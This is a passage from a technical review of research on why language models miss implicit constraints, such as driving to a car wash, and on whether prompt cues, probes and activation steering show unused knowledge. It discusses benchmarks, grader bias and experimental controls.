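| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

Qwen3-32B still favors walking to a car wash a kilometer away. The purpose of the trip affects its score, but not enough to change the answer.

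Li and colleagues conclude that the constraint shifts the curve without flattening it. That is broadly right, but a correlation ignores how steep the curves are, so it would be high even if one fell much less than the other. In Qwen3-8B, the gap between the errands is 8.8 at 10 meters but averages only 4.9 over all distances, so the constraint flattens that model's curve somewhat. A sloping curve is also compatible with good judgment, because a long distance is another reason to drive.

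The paper treats GPT-OSS-120B as right for a poor reason, since the model only slightly favors walking even when the coffee is 10 meters away. But from 10 to 200 meters, it prefers walking for coffee and driving for the car wash, which is what the paper's own paired test requires.

A cue that pushed another model uniformly toward driving could produce the same result. Suppose a cue lowered both of Qwen3-32B's scores at 10 meters by 6. Coffee would fall from +8.4 to +2.4 and the car wash from +4.9 to −1.1. Both answers would now be right, and selectivity, measured from the model's preferred answers, would rise from 0 to 1. But the gap between the scores would still be 3.5, so the cue would not have improved the model's ability to tell the errands apart. It would only have moved the scores to either side of zero, where the existing gap changes the answer. A shift can therefore improve advice,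 but researchers need the scores as well as the choices to tell whether the model also began to weigh the constraint more heavily.

### Five hundred everyday decisions

Li and colleagues built the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB) to see how far the problem extends beyond car washes. It has 500 prompts on topics such as shopping, travel and work. They tested 14 models, with ten answers per prompt, and had a language model grade the answers.

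Average accuracy on the 142 basic prompts with a hidden constraint was 84 percent. It was lowest, at 61.5 percent, on what the researchers call presence constraints, where something has to be at the destination, as with the car wash. Accuracy on other kinds, such as a tool that cannot do the job or a shop that doesn't offer the service, was 82 to 93 percent. In 19 scenarios that came in three versions, accuracy rose from 70 to 76 to 84 percent as the misleading detail became weaker.

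GPT-OSS-120B, the only model that passed the car-wash test on log-probabilities, had the lowest overall accuracy of the 14 models on HOB and got only 32 percent of the presence prompts right. The two tests use different questions, and HOB grades the model's written answers rather than its log-probabilities.

HOB also includes versions of its prompts with the constraint removed. Average accuracy on these was 74 percent, and 11 of the 14 models did worse than on the basic prompts. This suggests over-activation but doesn't establish it, because the rewritten prompts differ in more than the constraint. The two versions differ in length by about ten words on average, and only 4 of 100 pairs met the standard for a minimal change that the researchers later adopted.

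### One hundred matched pairs

They then built a benchmark to that standard, CORE-100, with 100 scenarios in which a very small edit reverses the right choice. In one, the edit changes "couch" to "lamp", which a person can carry. The two versions of each scenario differ in length by at most two words.

Five annotators from a trained pool of 22 judged each version of each candidate scenario, and none saw two versions of the same scenario. A scenario qualified only if at least four of the five agreed on the action for each version and two further annotators agreed that only the intended fact had changed. Of 141 candidates, 100 entered the benchmark. The researchers fixed the selection rule before they ran any model, apart from a recorded amendment that lowered the minimum rating for natural wording from 4 to 3 out of 5.

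Ten models then answered each prompt seven times, choosing between two labeled actions. The table shows the results with no added cue.

| Model | p_A | p_R | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
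| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Ordinary accuracy overstated every model's result by 0.04 to 0.11, because every model over-activated more than it under-activated. Pairing also moved Claude Opus 4.6 from first place to fourth and DeepSeek R1 from fifth to second. The margins of error for the top five models overlap, so their exact order is uncertain.

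The comparison favours the human raters because their ratings were also used to select the scenarios. Scenarios were kept only if at least four of five raters agreed on each version, so the raters' selectivity could not have been below 0.6. GPT-5.4's selectivity was 0.61, barely above that minimum.

Balanced accuracy weights both errors equally, but a user might not. Driving 50 meters to buy a gift card is a little wasteful, while walking to a car wash to have the car washed defeats the purpose of the trip. By that standard, the rarer error is worse, and it was again concentrated in presence constraints. Averaged over the ten models, p_A was 0.73 for the 16 presence scenarios and between 0.92 and 1.00 for the other kinds. GPT-5.4 was right in only 47 percent of its answers to presence scenarios but made no such mistakes elsewhere. When the errand was to have new tires put on a car at a shop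 across the street, the models recommended driving 46 percent of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got every presence scenario right, so the failure was no longer universal when Li and colleagues collected the answers in July 2026.

### Stating the missing fact

CORE-100 has two more versions of each scenario, each with an added clause. In one, the clause states the missing fact, such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry". In the other, the clause is an irrelevant placebo with the same length, grammar and position, such as "the couch has a light gray fabric cover". Subtracting the result with the placebo from the result with the fact isolates the effect of the fact. Without the placebo, it would be unclear whether an improvement came from the fact or from the extra mention of the couch, which could draw the model's attention whatever the clause said.

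The placebo clauses had almost no effect, changing accuracy by between −2.3 and +0.1 points. The real clauses helped mainly the models that tended to miss the constraint. Llama 4 Scout reached 97 percent accuracy with the real clause and 81 percent with the placebo. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B had net gains of 12 and 11 points, and no other model gained more than 7. Claude Opus 4.6, which had no room to improve, dropped by one point.

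Most of the models that overlooked the constraint could therefore apply it once they had read it. But the researchers added the clauses only to the versions in which the constraint applies, so the results don't show whether a stated fact would also reduce over-activation. Telling the model that the lamp weighs almost nothing would test this. That test might be more useful than the one they ran, since over-activation was the more common error in every model.

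### Prompts that ask for more thought

A user who has missed the constraint cannot state it, so general instructions matter more in practice. Li and colleagues tested three on each of four models: to think step by step, to list the conditions that must hold for the goal to succeed, and to break the goal into steps or resources. They registered their analysis of these twelve comparisons in advance.

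With twelve comparisons, one may well look significant by chance, so the researchers applied the Holm correction. This multiplies the smallest p-value by 12, the next by 11, and so on, where a p-value is the probability of a result at least as large if the prompt had no effect. The only comparison still significant after the correction was for DeepSeek R1, whose selectivity rose by 0.041 when the prompt broke the goal into steps (p = 0.0032 before the correction and 0.038 after). The same instruction lowered GPT-OSS-120B's selectivity by 0.056, but this change was not significant after the correction. Six of the twelve estimated effects were negative.

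A test that includes only problems with the constraint present can miss the harm a prompt does. The prompt to list conditions left GPT-5.4's accuracy on those problems almost unchanged (+0.004) but raised over-activation by 0.049. The "oracle-like" prompt, which asks the model to imagine that the most conspicuous resource or place is absent, did far more harm. In DeepSeek R1, it raised over-activation from 0.12 to about 0.43 and cut selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53, while accuracy with the constraint present hardly changed.

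These results don't show that attention cues are useless. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, so a cue could only have helped by reducing its over-activation. GPT-5.4 is a better test because it missed the constraint about 8 percent of the time, always in the presence scenarios. None of the four prompts corrected more than a small fraction of those misses.

The answer format may be part of the reason. Each reply had to give the choice, A or B, on its first line, so a model that doesn't reason before replying had to choose before it could list any conditions. The prompts changed selectivity most in DeepSeek R1, which does write a chain of thought first. They sometimes improved its selectivity and sometimes worsened it.

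The results from HOB, where the models answered in free text, are consistent with this. The instruction to list conditions raised the share of prompts that GPT-5.4 got right in all ten attempts from 66 to 75 percent. Li and colleagues treat this as an example of a misleading total, but GPT-5.4 improved both with the constraint present (72 to 82 percent) and with it removed (59 to 71 percent). Llama 4 Scout is a better example. Its total rose from 51 to 58 percent even though its score with the constraint present fell from 67 to 57 percent, because its score with the constraint removed rose from 28 to 58 percent. The average of its two scores still rose by about ten points. The prompts in HOB are not well matched, so this is weaker evidence than CORE-100 provides, but listing conditions may still help when a model can do it before answering.

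### Answering before reasoning

*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) reports the same problem of order in a product, InterviewMate. Jo put the STAR scheme into the product's full system prompt, which had grown to more than 60 lines. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended driving in 100 of 100 trials with the original ten-line prompt, but in 0 of 20 or 6 of 20 with the full prompt, depending on which job candidate's profile it contained.

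Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to state a conclusion first. A scheme that the model fills in afterwards cannot affect that conclusion. In a separate manual test, one reply opened with "Short answer: Walk", went through the scheme, noted that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving.

This explanation is plausible but untested. The long prompt also limits most answers to 30 to 60 words and has the model speak as a candidate in a job interview. Jo did not try moving the scheme or deleting the suspect lines. Jo also did not test Sonnet 4.6 without the scheme, so the model's perfect score doesn't show how much the scheme contributed.

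Jo also counted how many replies mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. Of the six replies that recommended driving under the full prompt, only two mentioned this. Another five mentioned it but were not scored as recommending driving. The scoring program looks for set phrases and may have missed some cases, but the right answer clearly sometimes appeared without the stated reason, and vice versa.

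### A benchmark made only of traps

Results on SaliTrap, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, are more favorable to cues. Each of its 1,145 questions asks for a plan that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling up an electric car at a gas station, and includes about six distracting numbers. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the problem and declined to make the plan only 55 percent of the time.

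All three instructions to look for an impossible premise substantially raised the success rate of the two models tested. An open-ended instruction to check feasibility first worked best. Requiring a formal verdict on feasibility worked least well, perhaps because the models wrote the verdict but did not act on it. In another experiment, the researchers repeated requests that a model had gone along with despite identifying the problem, this time adding a mild hint about feasibility. GLM-5.1 declined in 99 percent of its cases and Kimi-K2 in 93 percent.

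Every question contains a trap, however, so a model that objected to every request would score 100 percent. Li and colleagues' objection applies here, because the instructions may have made the models more likely to object without making them better at spotting impossible plans. Adding ordinary requests with the same amount of numerical detail would distinguish the two effects. The experiment with the mild hint uses only past failures, so some answers could improve by chance on a second attempt. It has no control that asks again without a hint, which would show how many do. The very high recovery rates make chance an unlikely explanation for most of the effect, but they don't measure false alarms.

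### A judge that knows too much

Even a well-designed pair can produce a false result if the grader is biased. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers from CORE-100, after a simple program had already extracted the choice from each. In one condition, GPT-5.4 saw only the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and it agreed with the program every time. In the other, it also saw a description of the scenario's constraint, such as "drive-through requires a vehicle".

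With that description, the judge still agreed about every answer to the versions in which the constraint applied. But it marked 95 of the 96 correct answers to the versions without the constraint as wrong. It applied the constraint where it no longer held, much as the tested models did. A study that used this judge would have reported massive over-activation in models that had chosen correctly.

### How far the results go

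CORE-100 measures choices between two fixed options. In ordinary use, a model could recommend walking but mention the car, or ask why the user is going to the car wash. The experiment tested four models with one wording of each instruction and did not vary how long they could reason. Small changes in wording can alter a cue's effect, so a better phrasing might have had a larger effect. Models may also have learned the answer to the car-wash question before the experiment, which would raise p_A. Pairing partly corrects for this, since a model that has memorized "drive" will tend to get the gift-card version wrong.

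### Prompts with the wrong meaning

A placebo clause had almost no effect in CORE-100, but irrelevant text is not always harmless. In an early study, *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) asked language models whether one sentence follows from another. They placed a proper instruction, a misleading one, an irrelevant remark, or nothing between the two sentences.

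T0++, which its developers had fine-tuned on many tasks with written instructions, scored 78 percent with both "Are we justified in saying" and "Is that grammatically correct?" All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that followed the second instruction would have answered yes every time and scored about 53 percent. T0++ still scored 72 percent with a remark that inflections are annoying and that it was good Middle English lost most of them. On average it did better with proper instructions, so their meaning had some effect. But most of the other models, after learning from a few examples, did as well with irrelevant remarks as with instructions.

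Nearly all the models did much worse with no text between the sentences, but a remark about Middle English helped about as much as the proper instruction. A researcher who compared only the instruction with no text would have concluded that the models benefited from understanding it. The models were far more sensitive to the answer words. Swapping "yes" and "no" as the labels lowered one small model's score by 22 points after 32 examples.

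These models are much weaker than current ones, but newer models also respond to text that seems irrelevant. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, searched for such text. A language model wrote 24 system prompts about topics such as secret archives and night watches, and a filter rejected any that mentioned the task. The researchers tested the remaining prompts on practice questions, had the language model write variations on the best five, and repeated this for three rounds.

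Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73 percent on seven benchmarks with the winning prompts, 68 percent with prompts from PromptWizard (a system that optimizes instructions for each task), and 60 percent with the best of seven standard prompts. Other winning prompts pushed models toward a particular answer. On graduate-level science questions, one kind made Qwen3.5-27B choose option A 99.7 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for a direct order to pick the first answer.

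Some of these prompts are more relevant than they look. For the option A experiment, the researchers suggested phrases such as "the initial path is the only path" to the model that wrote the prompts. This phrase doesn't mention answer options, but its meaning clearly favors the first one. When the researchers replaced the readable text with gibberish, the share of option A answers fell to 57 percent.

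Accuracy is harder to explain, because gibberish worked as well as readable text on the same science questions, with accuracies of 55 and 54 percent. The answer format may account for part of the gain. All the prompts contained a rule about how to give the final answer, and a prompt found for multiple-choice medical questions scored close to zero on arithmetic with the smallest model, probably because it asked for a letter. But a prompt with only the format rule did little better than guessing on a set of murder mysteries, so format doesn't explain the whole gain. Batorski and colleagues also chose the best of many candidates for each model and task, and most of the chosen prompts worked poorly elsewhere. Their results show that irrelevant text can steer a model, but not that a typical irrelevant sentence will.

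### What a cue experiment needs

None of these studies rules out every alternative explanation. Even CORE-100 has placebos only for the stated facts and not for the general instructions. To show that a cue improved a model's judgment, an experiment needs these controls:

- A matched version of each problem in which the constraint is absent, with the same cue added. Selectivity should rise, and the report should give both error rates.
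- A placebo of the same length, form and position as the cue. For a general instruction, this could be an equally long instruction about something harmless, such as tone.
- Repeated answers without the cue, especially if the experiment revisits only problems that the model got wrong.
- Several wordings of the cue and many different problems, all chosen before anyone sees the results.
- An answer format that lets the model reason before it commits itself, or a comparison of both orders.
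- Scoring that reads the choice directly, or a judge that sees only the facts of the version it is grading.
- Log-probabilities where they are available, to check whether the cue widened the gap between the two versions or moved both by the same amount.

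## Knowledge that a model has but does not use without a cue

A well-controlled experiment can show that a cue improved a model's judgment, but not whether the cue led the model to use knowledge it already had or gave it enough information to work out the answer from scratch. Psychologists have the same problem with human memory, because a person who produces a word after a hint may have remembered the word or guessed it from the hint.

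### Words that students had learned but could not recall

Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, distinguished two reasons why someone may fail to recall a word. The word may be unavailable, meaning that it is no longer in memory, or it may be available but inaccessible, meaning that it is in memory but the person can't retrieve it on that occasion.

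In their experiment, 929 high-school students in the Toronto area each heard a list of 12, 24 or 48 words, grouped under category names. "Weapons," for example, came before "bomb" and "cannon." The students knew they had to remember only the words. Half of them then wrote down the words they could recall on blank lines, and the other half did the same with the category names in front of them. The names helped with every list, although for one list the difference was small enough to be chance. They helped most with the list of 48 words from 48 categories, where students recalled about 35 words with the names and about 16 without.

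Both groups had heard the same lists in the same way, and nobody knew beforehand which test they would get, so on average the two groups had the same words in memory when the test began. The students who weren't given the names must have had many words in memory that they could not recall.

Guessing could produce the same result, since a student who sees "weapons" may write "cannon" without remembering it. Tulving and Pearlstone estimated this effect for a list where the category names helped relatively little. Students given the names wrote an average of 3.1 more words, of which 1.7 were correct. Guessing would have added only about 0.16 correct words, according to data on which words people associate with each category.

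Students who had the category names recalled words from more categories, but not more words from each category they remembered. That average was 2.32 with or without the names. The names reminded students of categories they would otherwise have missed.

A chat model's stored knowledge is easy to hold constant, because its parameters don't change between a prompt with a cue and one without. Guessing is much harder to rule out, because the model has learned from so much text that it may be able to construct the answer from the question and a small hint.

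### A first letter after 21 failures

In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on six open chat models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 series. The models had to name 2,406 English and Chinese words from their definitions. One of the six, Qwen2.5-72B, had paraphrased the definitions so that the prompts would not match a dictionary. Each model had 21 attempts at each word, one in which it always chose the most likely token and 20 with random sampling. A word with a 10 percent chance of appearing in each sample would still be missing from all 20 about 12 percent of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12).

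Depending on the model, 15 to 29 percent of the English words and 57 to 72 percent of the Chinese words never appeared. The models correctly picked most of these words in a multiple-choice test, which is weak evidence that they knew them, because a model can pick whichever option best fits the definition. When the options included a plausible wrong word in place of the correct one, models consistently chose the wrong word in 28 to 41 percent of cases.

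The main test therefore offers no answer options. It repeats the question and adds the first letter of the missing word, or the first character in Chinese. One definition described the belief that countries should manage their foreign relations independently, without consulting others. Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" all 21 times. When the prompt included the first letter, "u," the model answered "unilateralism" in 20 of 20 samples. It never gave that answer in 20 more samples without the letter, or in 20 with a wrong letter.

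Most cases were less clear-cut. The table shows how often a missed word appeared in a new set of attempts.

| New prompt | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Same question again | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| With the correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| With a wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

The correct cue added 50 points in English and 30 in Chinese compared with asking again. Asking again is the right baseline because some of the words had failed to appear only by chance. Human recall also varies without any cue. Koriat (2000) describes an experiment in which people took three recall tests in a row on the same list and recalled only about half of the words on all three.

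Wrong letters lowered the success rate below the retry rate, so the models were responding to the particular letter and not just to being given a hint. The cue might still have worked by helping them choose between several words that fit the definition equally well. To check this, three annotators reviewed the English words that models had missed and judged that about half of the definitions fit only one word. For those definitions, the gain was also about 50 points.

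### Finding a word or working it out

The first letter could have helped in two ways. The model may have already linked the definition to the word, and the letter made that link strong enough for the model to produce the word, which would be retrieval. Or the model may not have linked the two before, and searched the words it knows for one that starts with the right letter and fits the definition.

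The letter may only need to rule out other words for the model to produce the right one. Suppose a model gives "isolationism" a probability of 99 percent, "unilateralism" 0.4 percent, and all other words beginning with "u" 0.1 percent together. There would be a more than 90 percent chance that twenty samples did not include "unilateralism." If the letter only eliminated the words that don't begin with "u," the probability of "unilateralism" would rise to 0.4/0.5, or 80 percent. The model would already have had the word as a very unlikely answer, which Xia and colleagues count as availability because they define availability by whether a cue can bring the word out.

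The researchers tried several ways of distinguishing retrieval from search. When given the first letter or character of an invented word, the models produced that word in 0 of 1,600 English cases and 1 of 1,596 Chinese ones. This doesn't settle the question, because the prompt asked for a real word, so a search would also have ignored invented ones. In another test, they gave the first letter of a real word that fit the definition less well. English models produced that word for 14 to 21 percent of the definitions, compared with 53 to 73 percent for the correct word. This doesn't settle the question either, because a search would also favor the word that fits better.

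The most useful comparison used wrong words that fit the definition about as well as the correct one. English models still produced the correct word 29 points more often, which is harder to explain by search alone. But this figure comes from only 44 definitions and has a wide margin of error, and Chinese models showed no such difference. Success rates also differed by only about 9 points between letters that begin few words and letters that begin many, whereas simple elimination should work better when fewer words remain. Xia and colleagues conclude that they can't separate the two explanations without evidence that the word was already present in the model's activations before the cue.

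A first letter is also an unusually strong hint, since a user would have to know the answer to supply it. Telling the model to think step by step also recovered missing words, without revealing any part of the answer. With five attempts each, this instruction added 31 points over a plain retry in English but only 6 in Chinese. On 300 questions about facts other than vocabulary, the first-letter cue recovered only 2 percent of the answers.

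Asking a model whether it knows the word doesn't help much. After a failed attempt, the models could say either that they knew the word but couldn't retrieve it or that they didn't know it. They were about as likely to claim to know a word they failed to recognize in the multiple-choice test as one they recognized (odds ratio 1.06, where 1 means no relationship).

### Rivers and their lengths

Sometimes a model can state a fact when asked and still fail to use it. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten open models which of two rivers is longer, and separately asked for the length of each river. They did the same with building heights, city populations and seven other quantities. The models would have chosen correctly more often if they had followed their own numbers.

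The models often relied on superficial features, especially the order of the two names. Qwen3-1.7B was nearly twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position it favored. For the smallest models, a simple formula based on name order, popularity and word associations predicted the choices better than the models' own numerical estimates. Larger models relied more on their estimates, particularly when those were accurate.

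Written reasoning made models of every size rely more on the numbers. The instruction to reason contains no river lengths, so Lehmann and colleagues avoid the main difficulty with the first-letter cue. But their results don't show whether a model that answers directly leaves the lengths out of its calculation, or computes them and then gives too much weight to the order of the names.

### Praise for a birdhouse

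In the YouTube ads example, the model had to use information in the prompt as well as knowledge from training. Availability here would mean that the model encodes the relevant information as it processes the prompt, and researchers can look for signs of this in its activations.

In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) studied messages from people sharing something they had made. Some wanted appreciation and others criticism. For example, one person says that they don't usually share their work but are proud of this piece, and another asks for blunt criticism before publishing. Both messages end with the same words: "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Kwon used 60 objects and eight phrasings of each wish.

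To see whether a model registered the difference, Kwon trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a piece of information from a model's activations. The probe takes the numbers h that the model has computed at the end of the message, just before it replies, and estimates the probability that the person wants criticism:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Training finds the weights w and the constant b that best separate the two kinds of message. Kwon then tested the probe on a phrasing that was not in its training data. In Qwen2.5-3B, a small open chat model, the probe's accuracy rose from 74 percent at layer 6 to 100 percent at layer 24. A classifier given only the message's word counts got 48 percent, about chance. The final words were identical, so the difference there had to come from how the model had processed the earlier words.

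The probe did almost as well on two base models, with 99 percent accuracy, so fine-tuning did not create the distinction. Probing also detected the wish when the person only implied it, by saying that the object was a birthday present for their mother or was going into a portfolio. Accuracy in these cases was 87 to 95 percent across six chat models. Counting words got 65 percent, so the wording revealed some of the answer.

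Qwen2.5-3B nevertheless offered feedback to many people who hadn't asked for it. By default, about 65 percent of its replies respected the wish for appreciation. Kwon then used activation steering, adding a vector to the model's activations at layer 30. The vector pointed toward appreciation, in the direction found by training the same kind of probe at that layer. The share of replies that respected the wish rose to 82 percent with a moderate dose and 98 percent with a full one. A larger dose made the replies incoherent.

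| Model | Default | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

The probe reached 100 percent on all six models, but only the first three had a clear gap between what the probe could detect and how the model replied. Kwon worked alone as an independent researcher, and the experiments used small open models and mostly template messages. A program scored the replies by looking for phrases that offer feedback. Three people, including Kwon, checked a sample of 60 replies and mostly agreed with the program. By their judgments, steering raised the share of replies that offered feedback from 71 to 100 percent.

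### Four conditions for an unused constraint

Three of the researchers behind *The Model Says Walk* looked for a similar gap in problems like the car-wash question. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, set out four conditions for testing whether a model represents a constraint and whether it acts on it:

- **Knowledge:** a probe can tell from the model's activations whether the constraint applies, with an accuracy of at least 80 percent.
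- **Symmetry:** the probe is about equally accurate when the constraint is present and when it is absent.
- **Routing:** the probe's signal predicts how strongly the model prefers the correct answer, with a rank correlation of at least 0.30.
- **Repair:** copying activations from a prompt that states the constraint corrects the answer, but has little effect when the constraint doesn't apply.

One study defines a model as having an "activation bottleneck" if it meets every condition except routing, meaning that it represents the constraint and can act on it but does not reliably do so by default. The study tested two open models on 100 scenarios.

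| Measure | Qwen3-14B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 94.5% | 88.0% |
| Accuracy gap between present and absent | 1.1 points | 2.4 points |
| Correlation with the model's preference | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Effect of copying, constraint present | +6.4 | −0.07 |
| Effect of copying, constraint absent | −0.8 | +0.03 |

The last two rows give changes in log-probability. Copying the activations raised Qwen3-14B's odds in favor of the correct answer from about 4:1 to about 2,400:1. It had no effect on GPT-OSS-20B. Only Qwen3-14B meets the paper's definition of a routing failure, because GPT-OSS-20B also fails the repair condition. The paper nevertheless calls GPT-OSS-20B the "textbook" case.

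The routing test is also doubtful. The preference score appears to measure how strongly the model favors the correct answer to each version of a problem, so a model that used the constraint perfectly would score highly whether the constraint was present or absent. The probe's signal, however, is meant to differ between the two versions. The correlation between the score and the signal could therefore be close to zero even for such a model.

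### Stating a point and asking the model to look for it

Li, Krishnan and Padman also tested the four kinds of general prompt from the CORE-100 experiment, such as asking the model to list preconditions, on ten models. On average, each prompt raised accuracy by only 1 to 4 points when the constraint was present, but lowered it by 42 to 48 points when the constraint was absent. They conclude that the prompts make models more cautious without fixing the failure.

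The small gains are believable, but the huge losses may not be real. In the carefully matched pairs of CORE-100, asking GPT-5.4 to list conditions made it act on absent constraints about 5 points more often. Here the same kind of prompt lowered the model's accuracy by 45 points when the constraint was absent. A language model graded the answers, and it would produce this pattern if it applied the original constraint where it no longer held. GPT-5.4 made that mistake when it graded answers from CORE-100, but there is no direct evidence that the grader made it here. The paper also reports an impossible accuracy of −0.02 in a related experiment on longer reasoning.

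The four general prompts failed, but stating the constraint outright helped. Accuracy rose from 76 to 94 percent for both Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B, and all 14 models in the comparison improved at least slightly.

Kwon found the same difference between stating a point and asking the model to look for it. Telling Qwen2.5-3B explicitly that the person wanted appreciation raised the share of replies that respected this wish from 65 to 93 percent, about as much as steering did. A vague instruction to "consider what this person is looking for" lowered it to 45 percent. Kwon suggests that the model interpreted the instruction as encouragement to be more helpful, and so offered more feedback. This result comes from one instruction on one small model, and a different wording might have worked.

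The explicit instructions in the two studies differ, however, in how much new information they gave the model. Many of Kwon's messages already stated the wish outright, so the instruction largely repeated it. A model that succeeds only after such a repetition had failed to act on information already in its context. Li, Krishnan and Padman's statement supplied something the user had left unsaid, so a model that needed it may never have worked out the missing fact.

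### What a probe can read

A probe can find information that the model never uses, because the probe is trained on many labeled examples and learns to use any difference in the activations that helps to separate them. The information must be somewhere in the prompt, since the model has no other way of knowing what this user wants. A successful probe shows that the information is still present at a certain layer, in a form simple enough for the probe to read. It doesn't show that the information affects the answer, let alone that the model understands it.

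*Larry Caused the Car to Stop, But the Model Didn't Notice* (Butnaru, Creanga and Dinu, 2026) gives an example of how a probe can mislead. "Larry stopped the car" suggests that Larry used the brake, while "Larry caused the car to stop" suggests something less usual, such as throwing an obstacle into the road. The researchers tested whether DeBERTa, an older language model used to classify text, draws this inference. They paired such sentences with statements that the person had acted in a normal or an unusual way, and had DeBERTa classify whether the first sentence supported the second, contradicted it, or left it open. DeBERTa classified all 188 cases as left open.

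A probe on DeBERTa's activations, however, told the two kinds of sentence apart with 100 percent accuracy at several layers. The probe was mostly detecting grammar, so its accuracy didn't show that the model had picked up the difference in meaning but wasn't using it. Probes also had 87.5 to 97.5 percent accuracy in telling simple sentences from ones such as "The chef wanted the butter to melt," which are structured like the "caused" sentences but don't suggest an unusual action. In 29 of 30 comparisons, DeBERTa's activations for a sentence like "Larry caused the car to stop" were also closer to those for a description of the ordinary action than to those for the unusual one.

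Butnaru and colleagues gave Gemini Flash-Lite the same 188 problems with three different prompts. It got none right with a plain request, 41 right when asked to reason about what a speaker would usually imply, and all 188 right when the prompt explained the linguistic rule with examples. The perfect score is weak evidence of what the model already knew, as the researchers acknowledge. The prompt linked complex sentences to unusual actions, and the statements to judge contained the words "normal" and "unusual," so the model only had to match them up. The 41 correct answers are better evidence of unused knowledge, because that prompt didn't give the rule. However, the plain request may have been a different task, since the correct labels came from linguistic theory and "left open" is a reasonable answer to a question about what strictly follows.

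Kwon's probe has better controls than the one on DeBERTa, since the final words are identical and the test phrasings are new. But counting words is a weak baseline because it treats "flaws" and "weaknesses" as unrelated, while even a simple table of word meanings would place them close together. A classifier using such a table might also recognize a new request for criticism without representing the person's goal. In another test, Kwon had both groups make an explicit request, one for praise and the other for criticism. The probe reached at least 95 percent at its best layer, compared with 69 percent for counting words. This shows that the probe wasn't merely detecting a request, but not how much its performance depends on the meanings of single words.

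The constraint study has no word-based baseline. Its probe separates versions of a scenario with and without the constraint. In the Heuristic Override Benchmark, the source of the scenarios, the two versions differ in length by about ten words on average. The probe may have relied on length or on typical ways of removing a constraint. In GPT-OSS-20B, it was already 87.5 percent accurate at layer 4, close to its peak of 88 percent. A signal this early is more likely to come from the wording than from an inference about what the errand requires.

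### What changing the activations adds

Steering and copying activations test whether a change inside the model affects what it does, which a probe does not. Kwon also tried 48 random vectors of the same length on each of two Qwen models, and none changed the replies as much as the vector for appreciation, so that vector's effect was not just the result of an arbitrary disturbance. In another experiment, on whether people wanted emotional support or practical help, random vectors sometimes worked as well as the learned one. The probe could still detect the difference between the two, but Kwon had no good evidence that this difference inside the model affected its replies.

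A probe can also read information easily at a layer where changing that information has no useful effect. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe made no errors at layer 24, but steering there left the share of suitable replies at 67 percent, about the same as the default. Steering worked from layer 28 onward. This fits Kwon's view that the model encodes the wish before the wish affects the reply. But Kwon notes that the same order may occur with information that the model does use, so the order doesn't prove a failure.

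Steering can also change behavior without helping the model distinguish between users. When Kwon applied the vector for appreciation to messages that asked for criticism, the two smaller Qwen models almost stopped giving it. Feedback rates fell from 77 to 7 percent in one and from 80 to 12 percent in the other. By default, these models gave feedback about 40 percentage points more often to people who wanted it than to people who didn't. Steering reduced this difference to 10 points or less. In Llama-3.1-8B, the difference hardly changed, going from 25 points to 27.

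Steering did not repair the Qwen models by the standard of selectivity, because it pushed them toward praise regardless of what the person had asked for. Kwon interprets this as the added intention overriding the person's request, and points out that the vector is nearly unrelated to a direction based only on whether replies contained feedback. That interpretation may be right, but adding the same intention to seek appreciation for everyone can't show that the model would respond correctly if it made better use of the information it had already encoded about each person.

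Copying activations has a different problem, which is that the activations may contain information missing from the original prompt. Li, Krishnan and Padman took them from a prompt that stated the constraint. They copied from the last position of that prompt, at layer 27 of Qwen3-14B, where the activations may already have favored a particular answer. The small average change when the constraint was absent counts against a uniform push toward one answer, but large changes in opposite directions could also average out to almost nothing. Copying from an unrelated scenario would help separate these possibilities. The paper mentions such a control but reports no result for it.

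The lack of an effect in GPT-OSS-20B is hard to interpret for the opposite reason. Stating the constraint in the prompt greatly improved the model's answers, so the model can use the constraint when it is stated. The experiment shows only that copying numbers from a single position and layer was not enough to produce an effect, since the model may use information from earlier positions or work out its decision while writing its reasoning.

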